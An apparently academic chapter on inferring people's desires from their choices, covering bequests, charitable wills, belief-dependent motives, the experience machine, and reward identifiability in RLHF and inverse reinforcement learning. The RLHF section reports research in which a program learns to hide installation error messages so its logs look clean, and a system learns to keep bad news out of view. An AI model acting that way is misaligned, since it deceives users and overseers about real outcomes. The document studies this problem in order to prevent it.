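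The researchers combined such answers with the actual spending of 268 single people. Spending alone had set a clear minimum on the bequest motive for only 6 per cent of them. With the survey answers, the researchers estimated that bequest motives were common and extended well into the middle class. They also estimated that people without children disliked Medicaid more than parents did. If so, Hurd's two groups may have saved at the same pace for different reasons, with parents saving more for their heirs and people without children saving more for their own care.

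These answers share the weakness of all hypothetical choices, since nobody had to put real money into a box. Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, studied the real choice of whether to buy long-term care insurance, which separates the motives. Someone who cares only about her own consumption gets nothing from money left at her death, and insurance would let her spend more while she is alive. Someone who wants to leave a bequest loses less by keeping savings in reserve, because her heirs get whatever she doesn't need, so she has less reason to buy a policy that pays back only about 82 cents for each dollar of premiums. A bequest motive of this kind therefore increases saving and reduces insurance, whereas a fear of care costs increases both.

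Lockwood estimated his model on the savings and insurance of 3,386 single retired Americans. In the age group he used to measure insurance, 5.6 per cent had a policy. The best version of the model without a bequest motive predicted 15.3 per cent, and the version with one predicted 4.3 per cent. Among the richest quarter, 12.5 per cent had a policy, but the version without a bequest motive predicted 49.7 per cent. When he fitted that version to the savings of people in the middle of the wealth distribution, it predicted that 40.1 per cent of all retired people would have a policy.

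His data also show that an observer can sometimes identify one desire without identifying the rest of a person's psychology. In the version of the model that fitted best, people were unusually impatient and strongly averse to risk. When Lockwood assumed ordinary patience instead, estimated risk aversion fell by more than half, but the model fitted almost as well and the estimated bequest motive hardly changed. Patience and risk aversion affect saving and insurance in similar ways, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other, but nothing else in the model had the same effect as a bequest motive.

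Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, argue instead that insurance ownership may be low because the policies on sale are poor, even if people care a great deal about paying for care. They therefore relied on wealth and on detailed hypothetical questions put to 1,241 single customers of the investment company Vanguard. They estimated that, at every level of spending, an extra dollar was worth more to people when they needed care than when left as a bequest. Yet the desires to pay for care and to leave a bequest contributed about equally to saving, because everyone dies but not everyone needs care.

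The objection about insurance does not affect all of Lockwood's evidence, because he also rejected the version of his model without a bequest motive using savings alone. When he fitted that version to the poorest and richest parts of the distribution, it predicted that people in the middle would have about $29,600 more than they did, an error of 41 per cent. The evidence that a bequest motive exists therefore seems stronger than the evidence for its size relative to the desire for good care.

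Economists disagree about which estimates of the bequest motive are stronger. Lockwood describes the motive he estimates as weaker than the one in the 2011 version of the locked-box study, but in 2020 Ameriks and his new colleagues described the 2011 estimate as the weaker of the two. Lockwood notes that many such comparisons are ambiguous, because one estimate may imply that people start leaving bequests at a lower level of wealth, and another that they leave more of each extra dollar once they start.

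The size of a bequest is a poor guide to how much a person wanted to provide for heirs or to save for their own care. In one of the 2020 simulations, a man of average means needs care from age 85 to 89 and then dies. If he values money more when he needs care, he spends far more on care, but he also saves so much beforehand that his bequest is almost twice as large. An observer who saw only the bequests would think he cared more about his heirs.

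These studies also do not settle what people want when they want to leave money. Both survey studies use a warm-glow formula, in which the value a person gets from leaving a bequest depends only on its amount. If heirs' other wealth does not vary in the data, the formula would fit equally well if people also cared about that wealth.

### Asking about charity in a will

What people put in their wills depends heavily on what the lawyer asks, although a will seems to avoid the problem of mixed motives because nobody can use a legacy to pay for her own care.

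Sanders and Smith studied 2,670 wills that clients of a large British legal firm made by telephone in 2012 and early 2013. For most of 2012, the firm's lawyers did not bring up charitable gifts, and 5.9 per cent of clients left one. The researchers then randomly assigned each lawyer one of two scripts. Some lawyers asked, "Would you like to leave a charitable gift in your will?" Others said that many clients left such gifts, and asked whether there were any causes the client was passionate about.

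After adjusting for differences between clients and between lawyers, Sanders and Smith estimated that the plain question raised the share who gave by 5.4 percentage points and the longer script by about 11. Almost all of the effect came from people without children, whose rates rose by 16 points with the plain question and 31 with the longer script. Neither script significantly changed the share of parents who gave.

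Only the comparison between scripts was randomised, and it involved just nine lawyers. The comparison with the earlier period was also weakened by differences between the clients in the two periods. Across all clients, chance could explain the difference between the scripts after the full adjustments, but among people without children it could not. The published version, *Can simple prompts increase bequest giving?* (Sanders and Smith, 2016), reports that the social and emotional prompt raised the share by 50 per cent, whereas the earlier paper said that the share trebled. The two figures probably have different starting points. According to the University of Bristol's *Charity fundraising*, the simple reminder doubled the share and the emotional prompt then added another 50 per cent.

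An observer who read only the unprompted wills would conclude that 94 per cent of people preferred to leave charities nothing. One explanation for why more clients left a gift when asked is that many hadn't otherwise thought about it. If the plain question made every client consider a gift and changed nothing else, then about 11 per cent of people give once they have considered it, and about half of all clients must have considered it unprompted to produce the original 5.9 per cent. Before the call, all of them had received a guide that mentioned charity, but they may not have had it in mind.

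This explanation does not account for the longer script, under which about 17 per cent gave. Either some people who were asked the plain question had not really considered a gift, or the longer script changed how much people valued giving. Sanders and Smith suggest that it made refusing feel like departing from what others do, and made giving more emotionally rewarding. If so, an observer has to decide which of the two rates reveals what people want, and cannot do so from the wills alone.

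A parent who leaves nothing to charity is not necessarily indifferent to charities. She may want a hospice to survive as much as a childless person does but want even more to provide for her children, and her will shows only which desire was stronger.

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that tests ways of influencing behaviour, later ran eight smaller randomised trials with solicitors. It reported that 35 per cent of people say they would be happy to leave a gift in their will, but only 6.3 per cent do. The New Zealand Law Society's *Lawyers very influential in promoting legacy giving* reports that donations rose by 40 per cent among clients writing their first will when they were told that others had given, but the same message discouraged giving among clients revising an old will.

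One message, which described the good the gift would do after the client's death, did consistently worse than the others. This is surprising if people leave money to charity for what it will achieve, and it fits the idea that they value giving itself. But the message also reminded clients that they would be dead, which alone may have put them off. Sanders and Smith's model assumes pure warm glow, so their trial did not test that idea either. Researchers could test it directly by telling some clients that the charity had just received a large sum from somebody else. Clients who cared only about the charity's total funds would then leave less, as Mara does when her niece has money of her own.

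### Money when alive and money when dead

Even a perfect estimate of the bequest motive would say little about how good or bad Mara expects the world to be after her death. Life insurance shows why. Suppose she faces an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. A pension will pay her 100 if she lives and nothing if she dies. She can exchange part of it for life insurance, which pays her niece if she dies. Since the odds are even, a fair insurer offers 1 of cover for every 1 of pension she gives up. She maximises

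$$0.5\,\ln c+0.5\,\big(0.25\,\ln b+K\big).$$

The number $K$ is the value she places on everything about being dead that does not depend on the insurance money, including the loss of her own future and the performances of her quartet. She gives up 20 of her pension whatever $K$ is, because every choice includes the same $0.5K$. An observer learns how she trades money in one outcome against money in the other, but not how bad she thinks her death would be.

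The same is true of the retirement models. In the 2007 model, people cannot choose when they die, so adding a constant to the value of every bequest would not change any of their decisions. The formula gives every bequest a negative value, but this is not evidence that retired people expect the world to be bad without them.

We also can't tell from the insurance what Mara believes about the operation. She would buy the same cover on the same terms if she thought her chance of dying was one in three and the weight on her niece's money were 0.5 instead of 0.25. The economist Robert Aumann raised this kind of problem in a 1971 letter to the statistician Leonard Savage, using the example of a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man may prefer betting on her survival to betting on a coin toss, even if he thinks he is equally likely to win either bet, because money would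 mean little to him if she died. Economists call a person's values state-dependent when how much a prize is worth to them depends on what else is true.

The observer could learn more if Dreze's condition held and people could influence which state occurs. Suppose Mara can pay for a better surgeon, who would raise her chance of survival from 50 to 51 per cent. If $K$ is 0, she would give up to 5.5 of the 80 she expects to consume if she lives. If $K$ is 3, she would give up only about 1. If the observer knows how much she thinks the surgeon would help, her choice can therefore reveal something about $K$ that her insurance choices could not.

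The amount a composer would pay a surgeon to save her life would show only how much better she thinks it is to live than to die now. Suppose she is sure that orchestras will play her quartet for centuries, whether she dies this week or in twenty years, and that this is worth 100 to her. It adds 100 to the value of both outcomes, so she would pay the surgeon the same amount if she did not care about the quartet.

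## Outcomes the chooser will never observe

People often affect outcomes they never learn about. Suppose Mara hears an appeal for a stranger lost at sea and secretly pays for part of the search. Her gift raises the stranger's chance of rescue from 0.2 to 0.7, but she leaves the country the same day and will never hear the result. If the rescue is worth 10 to her, the gift is worth 10 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 5.

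Mara can influence the rescue, so her desire passes the test of possible influence, and an observer who sees her give can tell that she wants something. But she might only want to believe that the stranger survived. If full confidence in the rescue is worth 10 to her, and partial confidence is worth proportionately less, then raising her confidence from 20 to 70 per cent is also worth 5. This differs from warm glow because the gift would be worth nothing to her if she thought it useless.

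### Why ordinary choices do not separate fact from belief

Let $F$ be 1 if the stranger survives and 0 if not. Let $b$ be the probability Mara will later give to his survival, after whatever evidence $e$ reaches her. If she is a Bayesian, meaning that she revises her probabilities correctly as evidence comes in, then for any action $a$

$$\mathbb{E}[b\mid a]=\sum_e p(e\mid a)\,p(F=1\mid e,a)=\sum_e p(F=1,e\mid a)=p(F=1\mid a).$$

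Her expected later belief, $b$, equals the present probability of the fact, $F$. A reward of $10b$ therefore has the same expected value as a reward of $10F$, whatever she does.

Suppose an unreliable newspaper does reach her after she gives. It reports a rescue 90 per cent of the time if there was one and 20 per cent of the time if there was not. She has a 69 per cent chance of reading good news, which would raise her confidence in the rescue to 91 per cent, and a 31 per cent chance of reading bad news, which would lower it to 23 per cent. Weighted by those chances, her average confidence is still 70 per cent. She would also gain nothing by asking a friend to write only if the stranger survived, because she could then infer from silence that he had died.

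Watching her in more environments does not help to tell the two motives apart. A chooser who cannot observe a fact has to plan using her beliefs about it, and given those beliefs, the expected reward for the fact is $10b$. The two motives therefore lead to the same policy wherever her beliefs follow the evidence.

They differ when she can change her belief without changing the probability of the fact. Suppose a hypnotist offers to make her certain that the stranger survived and to make her forget the session. Without the gift, his chance of survival stays at 0.2. The offer is worth 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8 to her if she values the belief and nothing if she values the rescue. She must forget the session because a Bayesian who remembered it would know that her certainty was not evidence that he survived.

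### Donors who treat silence as good news

People may be able to convince themselves that an outcome they never observe was good. In *A Theory of Good Intentions*, Niehaus (2017) models a donor who values his beliefs about the people he helps and adopts the most pleasant ones the evidence allows. If he hears that someone stole his donation, he accepts it, but if he hears nothing, he concludes that all went well.

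Suppose Mara is such a donor. A charity's method has a 50 per cent chance of working, and her gift is worth 10 to her if it works and nothing if it does not. She has a one-in-five chance of later learning whether it worked. She will be disappointed only if the method fails and she hears about it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so she values the gift at 9. She would value it at 5 if she were certain to learn the result, and at 10 if certain never to learn it. Someone who cared about the result and judged the odds correctly would value it at 5 in all three cases.

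She still updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, but she starts with a favourable view of whatever she will not observe. Niehaus notes that a researcher therefore cannot recognise this kind of donor without further data, such as how often the charity succeeds. Even that data would not distinguish her from an ordinary optimist who cares about the result. But an optimist's gift, unlike hers, would not depend on the chance of later feedback.

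In an experiment by Jhunjhunwala, people put more effort into learning about charities before donating if they knew they would later see a ranking of the charities. As Niehaus points out, this should make no difference to someone who cares only about actual outcomes. It could matter to someone who also dislikes discovering that she chose badly. In another experiment, by Dana and colleagues, only 56 per cent of people dividing money chose to see free information about how their choice would affect the recipient. This is stronger evidence against a concern for the recipient's actual payoff, because the information could have helped people increase it. However, people who ignored it may have cared little about the recipient and wanted to avoid feeling selfish.

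Niehaus also makes the stronger claim that a gift to malnourished children cannot literally come from preferences about the children's outcomes, since these "occur far outside of your experience". This does not follow, because Mara's gift, like her will, comes from what she wants and expects when she makes it. The model shows that a desire for pleasant beliefs could explain many gifts, but not that it must.

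### Paying for useless knowledge

So far, we have assumed that the value of a belief to Mara is proportional to its strength. If certainty is worth more to her than that, she will pay to find out what happened. If she enjoys hope, she may pay to avoid finding out. The table shows her options after she has made the gift, when nothing she learns can help the stranger.

| What she values | Worth without news | Average worth if she learns the truth | What she would pay |
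|---|---|---|---|
| The rescue, or belief in proportion to its strength | 7 | 7 | Nothing |
| Belief, with extra value on certainty ($10b^2$) | 4.9 | 7 | Up to 2.1 to find out |
| Belief, with extra value on hope ($10\sqrt b$) | 8.4 | 7 | Up to 1.4 not to find out |

Someone who cares only about the rescue would pay nothing for useless knowledge, because it does not change the stranger's chances, but she would pay for useful knowledge. Suppose the rescue is worth 10 to her and she can fund one of two search teams. One team would raise his chance of rescue by 0.5 and the other would not change it, but she cannot tell which is which. A guess is worth 2.5 to her on average and an informed choice is worth 5, so she would pay up to 2.5 to learn where he was last seen if that told her which team to fund. But she would pay the same if she valued her own belief that he is rescued in proportion to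 its strength. Her choices are evidence of some further motive only if she seeks or avoids useless knowledge.

People will accept pain to learn something they cannot use. In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed 40 people the two amounts they could win on a coin flip, without saying which side paid which. Participants could find out which amount they had won by accepting a painful burst of heat on the forearm. If they refused, they saw how the coin landed but never learned what they had won. The winnings went into their total either way. They accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials, and were more willing when the average prize was larger or the two prizes were further apart.

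A reward for certainty could explain why the gap mattered. If the belief-reward is the square of the expected prize, the gain from learning the result is a quarter of the squared gap. But this gain does not depend on the average prize, so the formula cannot explain the whole pattern. People may simply be more curious when more is at stake.

Participants who paid to learn their winnings could also have wanted the winnings themselves, so these choices do not show that they cared only about knowing. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* lists other sacrifices that people have made for such information, including physical effort and substantial shares of their winnings. A desire for information can also mislead an observer about a person's other desires. According to *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making*, people took more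 risks when they could learn the result sooner, even though learning it sooner could not change the result. If Mara chose a risky search team because it sent reports, an observer might wrongly conclude that she liked risk.

The results also suggest that an observer should not assume people have the same attitude to all information. People sought news about lotteries but often avoided news about how their choices affected others, perhaps because the effects of a selfish choice, unlike lottery results, could reflect on their character.

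### Choosing an experience machine

The hypnotist's offer is a small version of a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, an "experience machine" can give people any experiences they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and makes them forget they are connected to it. Someone who cares only about her own experiences and beliefs should agree to be connected. Refusing suggests that a person also wants some of the things she would experience to be real.

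Most people refuse Nozick's original offer. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students (84 per cent) preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the rules of the example, such as the worry that the machine might break down.

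People may also be reluctant to leave whatever life they have. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives, 50 per cent when they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13 per cent when they were really in a maximum-security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent figure, which overstates the effect of reversing the choice, since people have other reasons to avoid prison. The fairer comparison is between 84 and 54 per cent, though these figures come from different groups and De Brigard had only 24 students for each version. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) argues that people may refuse to plug in because they are attached to the status quo and averse to risk.

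To reduce the first problem, Weijers asked what a stranger who had already spent half his life in such machines should do. Of those asked, 55 per cent said he should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against the theory that only experiences matter to well-being.

Relationships also affect the answers. In Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, 42 per cent of 140 Americans said that accepting a place would be best for them. The share was 68 per cent in a second group of 101, who imagined that their families and friends had already entered separate machines. The machine offered convincing company in both versions, but in the second, staying out no longer gave people contact with their real families and friends. The higher share therefore fits a desire to be with the real people and not with copies, which is a desire about a fact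 that the machine's user could not check. It need not mean that people care less about reality than about company.

These studies mostly test judgments about what would be good for someone, rather than about what that person wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son" as failures to follow the instructions, because moral concerns are irrelevant to well-being. Such an answer is still useful evidence of desire, since it describes something the person wants for other people whether or not she will know about it. Judgments of well-being may also understate how much people care about the facts. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that ordinary uses of "happy", "doing well" and "good life" were far more sensitive to a person's inner state than to outside conditions. Someone could say that a deceived man is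 doing well and still strongly want not to be deceived.

Two other designs come closer to isolating whether people care about being in touch with reality. Rowland asked people to choose between two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, and more than 90 per cent chose the one in touch with reality. They could not answer that the lives were equally good, so even a faint preference for that life, or a slight doubt that pleasure is all that matters, would have been enough for them to choose it. Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that improves people's feelings without changing what they perceive, and acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Some people may have refused the machine because it cut them off from the world, but a pill is also more familiar, which could also explain some of the rise.

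A cleaner test would offer Mara two machines that give identical experiences, except that choosing one also pays for a search that saves a stranger. She would leave her present life either way and remember nothing about the stranger. If she chose the machine that saves him even if it gave her a slightly less pleasant life, she would show that she cared about more than her later experiences. An observer would still have to rule out the brief satisfaction of making the choice, and people would again be answering a hypothetical question.

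### Feedback from someone who cannot see everything

Developers of AI systems face a practical version of this problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare examples of what a system has done, and the system learns to produce results they prefer, but those people often see only part of what happened.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe a program that installs software and can hide its error messages. If the user trusts a log without errors, the program learns to hide them. An observer who assumes that people see everything will treat a preference for what looks good as a preference for what is good, and will train the program to do what the hypnotist offered to do for Mara.

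The paper proves a result for cases where each state always produces the same observation. If a policy looks best to the person but is not truly best, then compared with a truly best policy that does not look best, it must lead her to overestimate its results more, or to underestimate them less while its actual results are worse, or both.

Lang and colleagues then ask what an observer could learn by modelling the person's beliefs correctly. Let $G$ be the return function, which gives the discounted total reward of each possible history. The belief matrix $\mathbf B$ has a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each history, and its entries are the probabilities that the person gives to the histories after seeing those observations. Multiplying $\mathbf B$ by $G$ gives the return she expects from each sequence. She prefers sequence $o$ to sequence $o'$ with probability

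$$P(o\succ o')=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[(\mathbf BG)(o)-(\mathbf BG)(o')]/\sigma\big)},$$

which is the softmax rule applied to two options.

Their Theorem 5.2 says which return functions would produce the same answers. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns a reward function into its return function. The image of $\Gamma$, written $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains every return function that some reward function can produce. The kernel of $\mathbf B$, written $\ker\mathbf B$, contains every function of histories whose expected value is zero after every sequence of observations. A return function $\tilde G$ gives the same choice probabilities as $G$ for all pairs of observation sequences if and only if

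$$\tilde G=G+G'+c\quad\text{for some } G'\in\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma \text{ and some constant } c.$$

In particular, the choices determine $G$ up to an added constant if and only if $\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma=\{0\}$.

Suppose an assistant sends Mara's money to one of two villages, and the receipt does not show which. She thinks each is equally likely. The two histories have returns of 10 and 0 if she wants the first village to have the money, and 0 and 10 if she wants the second to have it. Either way, she expects a return of 5 from the receipt. If getting her money back is worth 3, she prefers the receipt with probability 88 per cent whichever village she favours.

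The difference between the two return functions is (10, −10). Its average under her equal beliefs is zero, so it lies in the kernel of $\mathbf B$. Rewards attached to the last state of each history can produce it, so it also lies in the image of $\Gamma$. The observer therefore cannot learn which village she wants to help, however much feedback she gives. An assistant that guessed wrong would send every payment to the other village. Lang and colleagues emphasise that this ambiguity is worse than potential shaping because it can change which policy is best.

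The observer could work out which village Mara favours without her ever learning where the money went. This only requires evidence that shifts her beliefs in different ways. Suppose some receipts have a smudged postmark that makes the first village 60 per cent likely. She expects 6 from such a receipt if she favours the first village and 4 if she favours the second. She would then choose the receipt over getting her money back with probability 95 per cent in the first case and 73 per cent in the second.

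The observer also has to know how far Mara's beliefs shift. If the postmark raised her confidence only to 55 per cent, but the observer assumed 60, the observer would infer a difference of 5 in how much the two villages mattered to her, when the true difference was 10. Lang and colleagues prove that, when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Their bound on these errors weakens when different observations lead to nearly the same beliefs, as they do here.

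Partial observation does not always leave an ambiguity. In another of the paper's examples, the user cannot tell from an empty log whether a program installed a package successfully or skipped it, but her feedback still determines the return function. Her feedback could miss only differences between histories that no sum of rewards for individual states could produce. The researchers compared standard training with training that used the correct belief matrix in four simulated cases. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. The theory still predicted an ambiguity in one of those three, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

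The theorem assumes that Mara cares about what happened. If she cared instead about believing that it happened, with reward proportional to her confidence, her expected reward from each receipt would not change, and neither would her feedback. The model also assumes that she has a probability for every complete history. Lang and colleagues concede that people do not form beliefs about the whole state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling people's expectations about the features they care about. The observer then has to work out what those features are.

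### Desires for things that may not exist

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* starts from the observation that people mostly care about things they infer rather than perceive directly, such as whether a smiling person is really happy. Statisticians call these latent variables. One of the post's examples is a person who went missing ten years ago. Someone who wants the missing person to have a happy life may never find out whether he did. Her behaviour depends only on her estimate of how he is doing, but her desire is about how he is actually doing.

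The post imagines an AI system that learns by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They rank a world low if they see news of mass killings in it, but not if the killings go unreported. The system may conclude that they want killings to stay out of the news.

The same reasoning leads to a harder problem, because a latent variable belongs to a person's model of the world, and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to it. Suppose Mara lights a candle every week because she believes that it may help her father's restless ghost to find peace. As with her prayers, an observer who knows her beliefs can learn something about how strong this desire is. But if there are no ghosts, the observer still cannot say what would fulfil it. Believing that the ghost is at peace would not fulfil it, because she would turn down the hypnotist here too. Wentworth's problem is to find what in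 the world, or in somebody else's model of it, corresponds to a variable in hers.

One reply is to translate between the two models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that replaces its model of the world and has to carry its values over. If $U$ assigns values to the states of the old model, and $\phi$ matches each state $s$ of the new model to a state of the old one, then $U(\phi(s))$ is the value of $s$. The paper proposes choosing a match that makes the two models predict similar sensory data. This works well for a village, which both models contain in some form, but it may give an answer for the ghost even if there is no good one. If the closest match for "candle lit" is "ghost at peace", the translation gives lit candles the value Mara placed on the ghost being at peace.

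Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask instead when a translation is certain to exist. Suppose two people agree about the probabilities of two observations but may explain them with different latent variables, each of which must account for everything that connects the observations. The first person can be sure that her variable is determined by the second person's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if she could work out the value of hers from either observation alone.

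The condition is sufficient because information that appears in both observations must pass through anything that fully explains the connection between them. It is necessary because the second person could use one of the observations as the explanation. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

Suppose two travellers separately photograph the place where Mara's village was. Each photograph shows whether the village still stands, and the two are otherwise unrelated. An observer whose model explains why the photographs agree must therefore have some equivalent of "the village stands". This holds even if Mara never sees the photographs. The theorem gives no such guarantee for her father's forgiveness, because he may have left only faint signs of it in a few letters, none of which settles the matter. An observer may still understand what she means by it. No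 photograph or letter could settle whether the ghost is at peace.

A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* objects to looking for a general method of translation. People have often discovered that something they valued did not exist, and have had to decide what to care about instead. The commenter proposes learning how people think such changes should go. An observer might watch what Mara does if she stops believing in ghosts. If she still lights the candles, she may also have wanted all along to honour her father, which her earlier behaviour could not have shown. But she may have acquired that wish only when she lost the other one, and the observer could not determine which from her new choices alone.

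## Acting for someone whose wishes were not identified

Someone who acts for Mara does not always need to know everything she wants. Suppose an assistant plans her working years using a reward function from one of three observers. All three agree that work is worth 3 and rest 2, but they assign values of 0, 10 and −10 to each year the village survives. As long as nobody can influence the village, all three reward functions lead to the same plan, so the assistant can use any of them.

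Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity tolerance and give a general criterion for it. With $f$ again standing for the source of data, let $g$ turn a reward function into whatever somebody wants to compute from it, such as a plan. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

In other words, two reward functions that the data cannot distinguish must give the same result. If the assistant's only goal is to reproduce Mara's behaviour in the environment where the observer watched her, $f$ and $g$ are the same function, so the condition always holds.

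Some more demanding uses, such as ranking policies, are also safe for a softmax chooser, because all the reward functions that fit the chooser's behaviour rank the policies in that environment in the same way. A perfectly optimal chooser reveals less. If Mara chose optimally and composed every year, even though she could also teach, an observer would know that composing was best but not whether teaching or resting came second. That would matter to an assistant who could find only a fairly good plan.

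Both guarantees depend on a correct model of the chooser. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the ranking stays correct if the estimate of the noise, $\sigma$, is wrong, but not if there is any other mistake about the softmax rule. An assistant who needs only the best policy can tolerate more mistakes, as long as Mara takes the best action more often than any other in every state.

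### Using the reward in a changed environment

These guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. The same paper proves that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well have different optimal policies in the new environment. However small the change, some of these reward functions are as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows.

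A tiny change in the chance of an outcome can reverse an assistant's decision. The orchestra performs half of the scores Mara posts, and posting one is worth 3 to her on average. A reward of −197 for a performance and 203 for a refusal gives the same average. If the chance of a performance rises to 51 per cent, the average under this reward falls to −1, and an assistant using it would stop posting her scores. Nobody would seriously think that Mara had such desires, but her old behaviour does not rule them out. The proof, like that of the earlier result about redistribution, relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

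The paper proves the same for a changed discount factor, where the problem comes from potential shaping. If the Studio has a potential of 12 in Mara's example, the rewards become 13.8 for going to the Studio to work, 1.8 for staying there to work, −10 for returning Home and 2 for resting at Home. These rewards explain her behaviour perfectly at her own discount factor of 0.9. But an assistant that plans for her with a discount factor of 0.99 tells her to rest, because resting at Home for ever scores 200 and going to the Studio to work for ever scores only 192. With her real rewards, rest would score 200 and work 300.

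These theorems concern rewards inferred from a single environment. Rolland and colleagues ask when rewards that fit two environments are good enough for a third, even if they remain ambiguous. Their answer is that watching the chooser in the third environment must add no further information about the reward. Let $M_{12}$ be the matrix from their rank test for the first two environments, and $M_{123}$ the corresponding matrix for all three. The rewards generalise if and only if

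$$\operatorname{rank}M_{123}-|S|=\operatorname{rank}M_{12}.$$

The third environment adds $|S|$ new unknowns, one for the value of each state. If the rank rises by exactly $|S|$, the new equations determine those values and nothing else. If the rank rises by more, the new equations also rule out some rewards that fitted before and would have led to wrong advice.

Mara's four states combine Home or Studio with a standing or vanished village, and the first two environments gave a rank of 6. If the third has a different pattern of floods, or a climate more dangerous to the village, the combined rank is 10. Since 10 − 4 = 6, the condition holds, and any reward that fitted before will still work. But if Mara could improve the village's chances by campaigning for it during a year of rest, the combined rank would be 11 and the condition would fail.

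The environments can otherwise differ a great deal. In Rolland and colleagues' investment model, the random changes in a firm's productivity had a standard deviation of 0.02 in one environment and 0.04 in the other. The condition still held for a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6, so an observer could predict the firm's investments there without knowing whether it cared about productivity for its own sake. They also show that observing behaviour at two discount factors can be enough to plan for any other discount factor. This works, for example, if there is an action that can be taken before or after any other action without changing where the two together lead.

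### A helper who can protect the village

Now suppose a helper, who may be a person or an AI system, can raise the village's yearly chance of survival from 0.95 to 0.99. Doing so would cost Mara 5. With $w$ again as the worth to her of each year of survival, the gain is

$$\frac{w}{1-0.9\times0.99}-\frac{w}{1-0.9\times0.95}=9.17w-6.90w\approx2.28w.$$

The helper should act only if $2.28w$ exceeds 5, that is, if $w$ is above 2.20. But Mara had no influence over the village in the years when the observer watched her, so the observer cannot infer $w$ from her behaviour in those years. The criterion of ambiguity tolerance fails because $w = 0$ and $w = 10$ predict the same years of work and rest, but the helper should act only if $w = 10$.

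The helper's extra power causes the problem. If an assistant had served Mara well before it had that power, its record could make people too confident in its reward function when it first gained influence over the village.

### What algorithms do with the missing number

An algorithm that returns a single reward function must assign $w$ a value. That value comes from the algorithm's design or the observer's assumptions, and the output may not show this.

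Some algorithms choose the smallest rewards that explain a person's behaviour. For Mara's choices between work and rest, the reward function with the smallest sum of squares gives 0.5 to work and −0.5 to rest, whether the village stands or not. This sets $w$ to 0, so the helper does nothing. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward function. Favouring simple reward functions has much the same effect, since a term for the village adds complexity without improving the fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the candidates by favouring rewards that are sparse or have a simple structure. That is reasonable when the true rewards are simple, but Mara's behaviour cannot show whether hers are.

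Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability for each possible value of $w$, and revise it in the light of the data $D$. Since $D$ is equally likely whatever $w$ is,

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}=p(w).$$

However long the observer watches Mara, the observer's beliefs about $w$ will not change unless the prior links $w$ to something observable. For example, if the observer thinks that hard-working people tend to care about distant villages, seeing Mara work hard will raise the estimate of $w$. But that increase comes from the observer's beliefs about people in general, which may be wrong about Mara.

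Observing more people does not necessarily help either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves that data from additional imperfect choosers never enlarges the set of candidate rewards. The set shrinks if a new chooser tries actions nobody had tried before and is close enough to optimal. But the method is meant to recover the set of rewards under which the best behaviour is optimal. Without influence over the village, that set contains rewards with different values of $w$, so the method could succeed completely without helping the helper.

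### Choosing under a range of possible rewards

The helper could instead keep all the candidates and choose an action that is reasonable under each of them. A common rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available.

If the helper is sure that $w$ lies between 0 and 10, acting is most regrettable when $w$ is 0, because Mara loses 5 and gains nothing. Holding back is most regrettable when $w$ is 10, because she misses a gain of 22.8 − 5 = 17.8. The helper should therefore act, since 5 is the smaller loss. If $w$ could be anywhere between −10 and 10, Mara might want the village gone. Acting could then leave her worse off by 22.8 + 5 = 27.8, which is more than the 17.8 she could miss if the helper held back, so the helper should hold back.

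| Rule | $w$ from 0 to 10 | $w$ from −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick any $w$ that fits | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Best average result, all values equally likely | Act (average gain 6.4) | Hold back (average loss 5) |
| Smallest largest regret | Act (5 against 17.8) | Hold back (27.8 against 17.8) |
| Best worst total, if a standing village is worth $w$ and a vanished one 0 | Hold back | Hold back |
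| Best worst total, if a standing village is worth 0 and a vanished one $-w$ | Act | Act |

The last two rows show why the helper should not maximise Mara's worst possible total. Both describe the same desire, since in each the village's survival is worth $w$ a year more than its loss. For each value of $w$, they differ only by an added constant, which no choice could reveal, yet they lead to opposite advice. Regret avoids this problem because it compares two actions under the same reward function, so the constant cancels.

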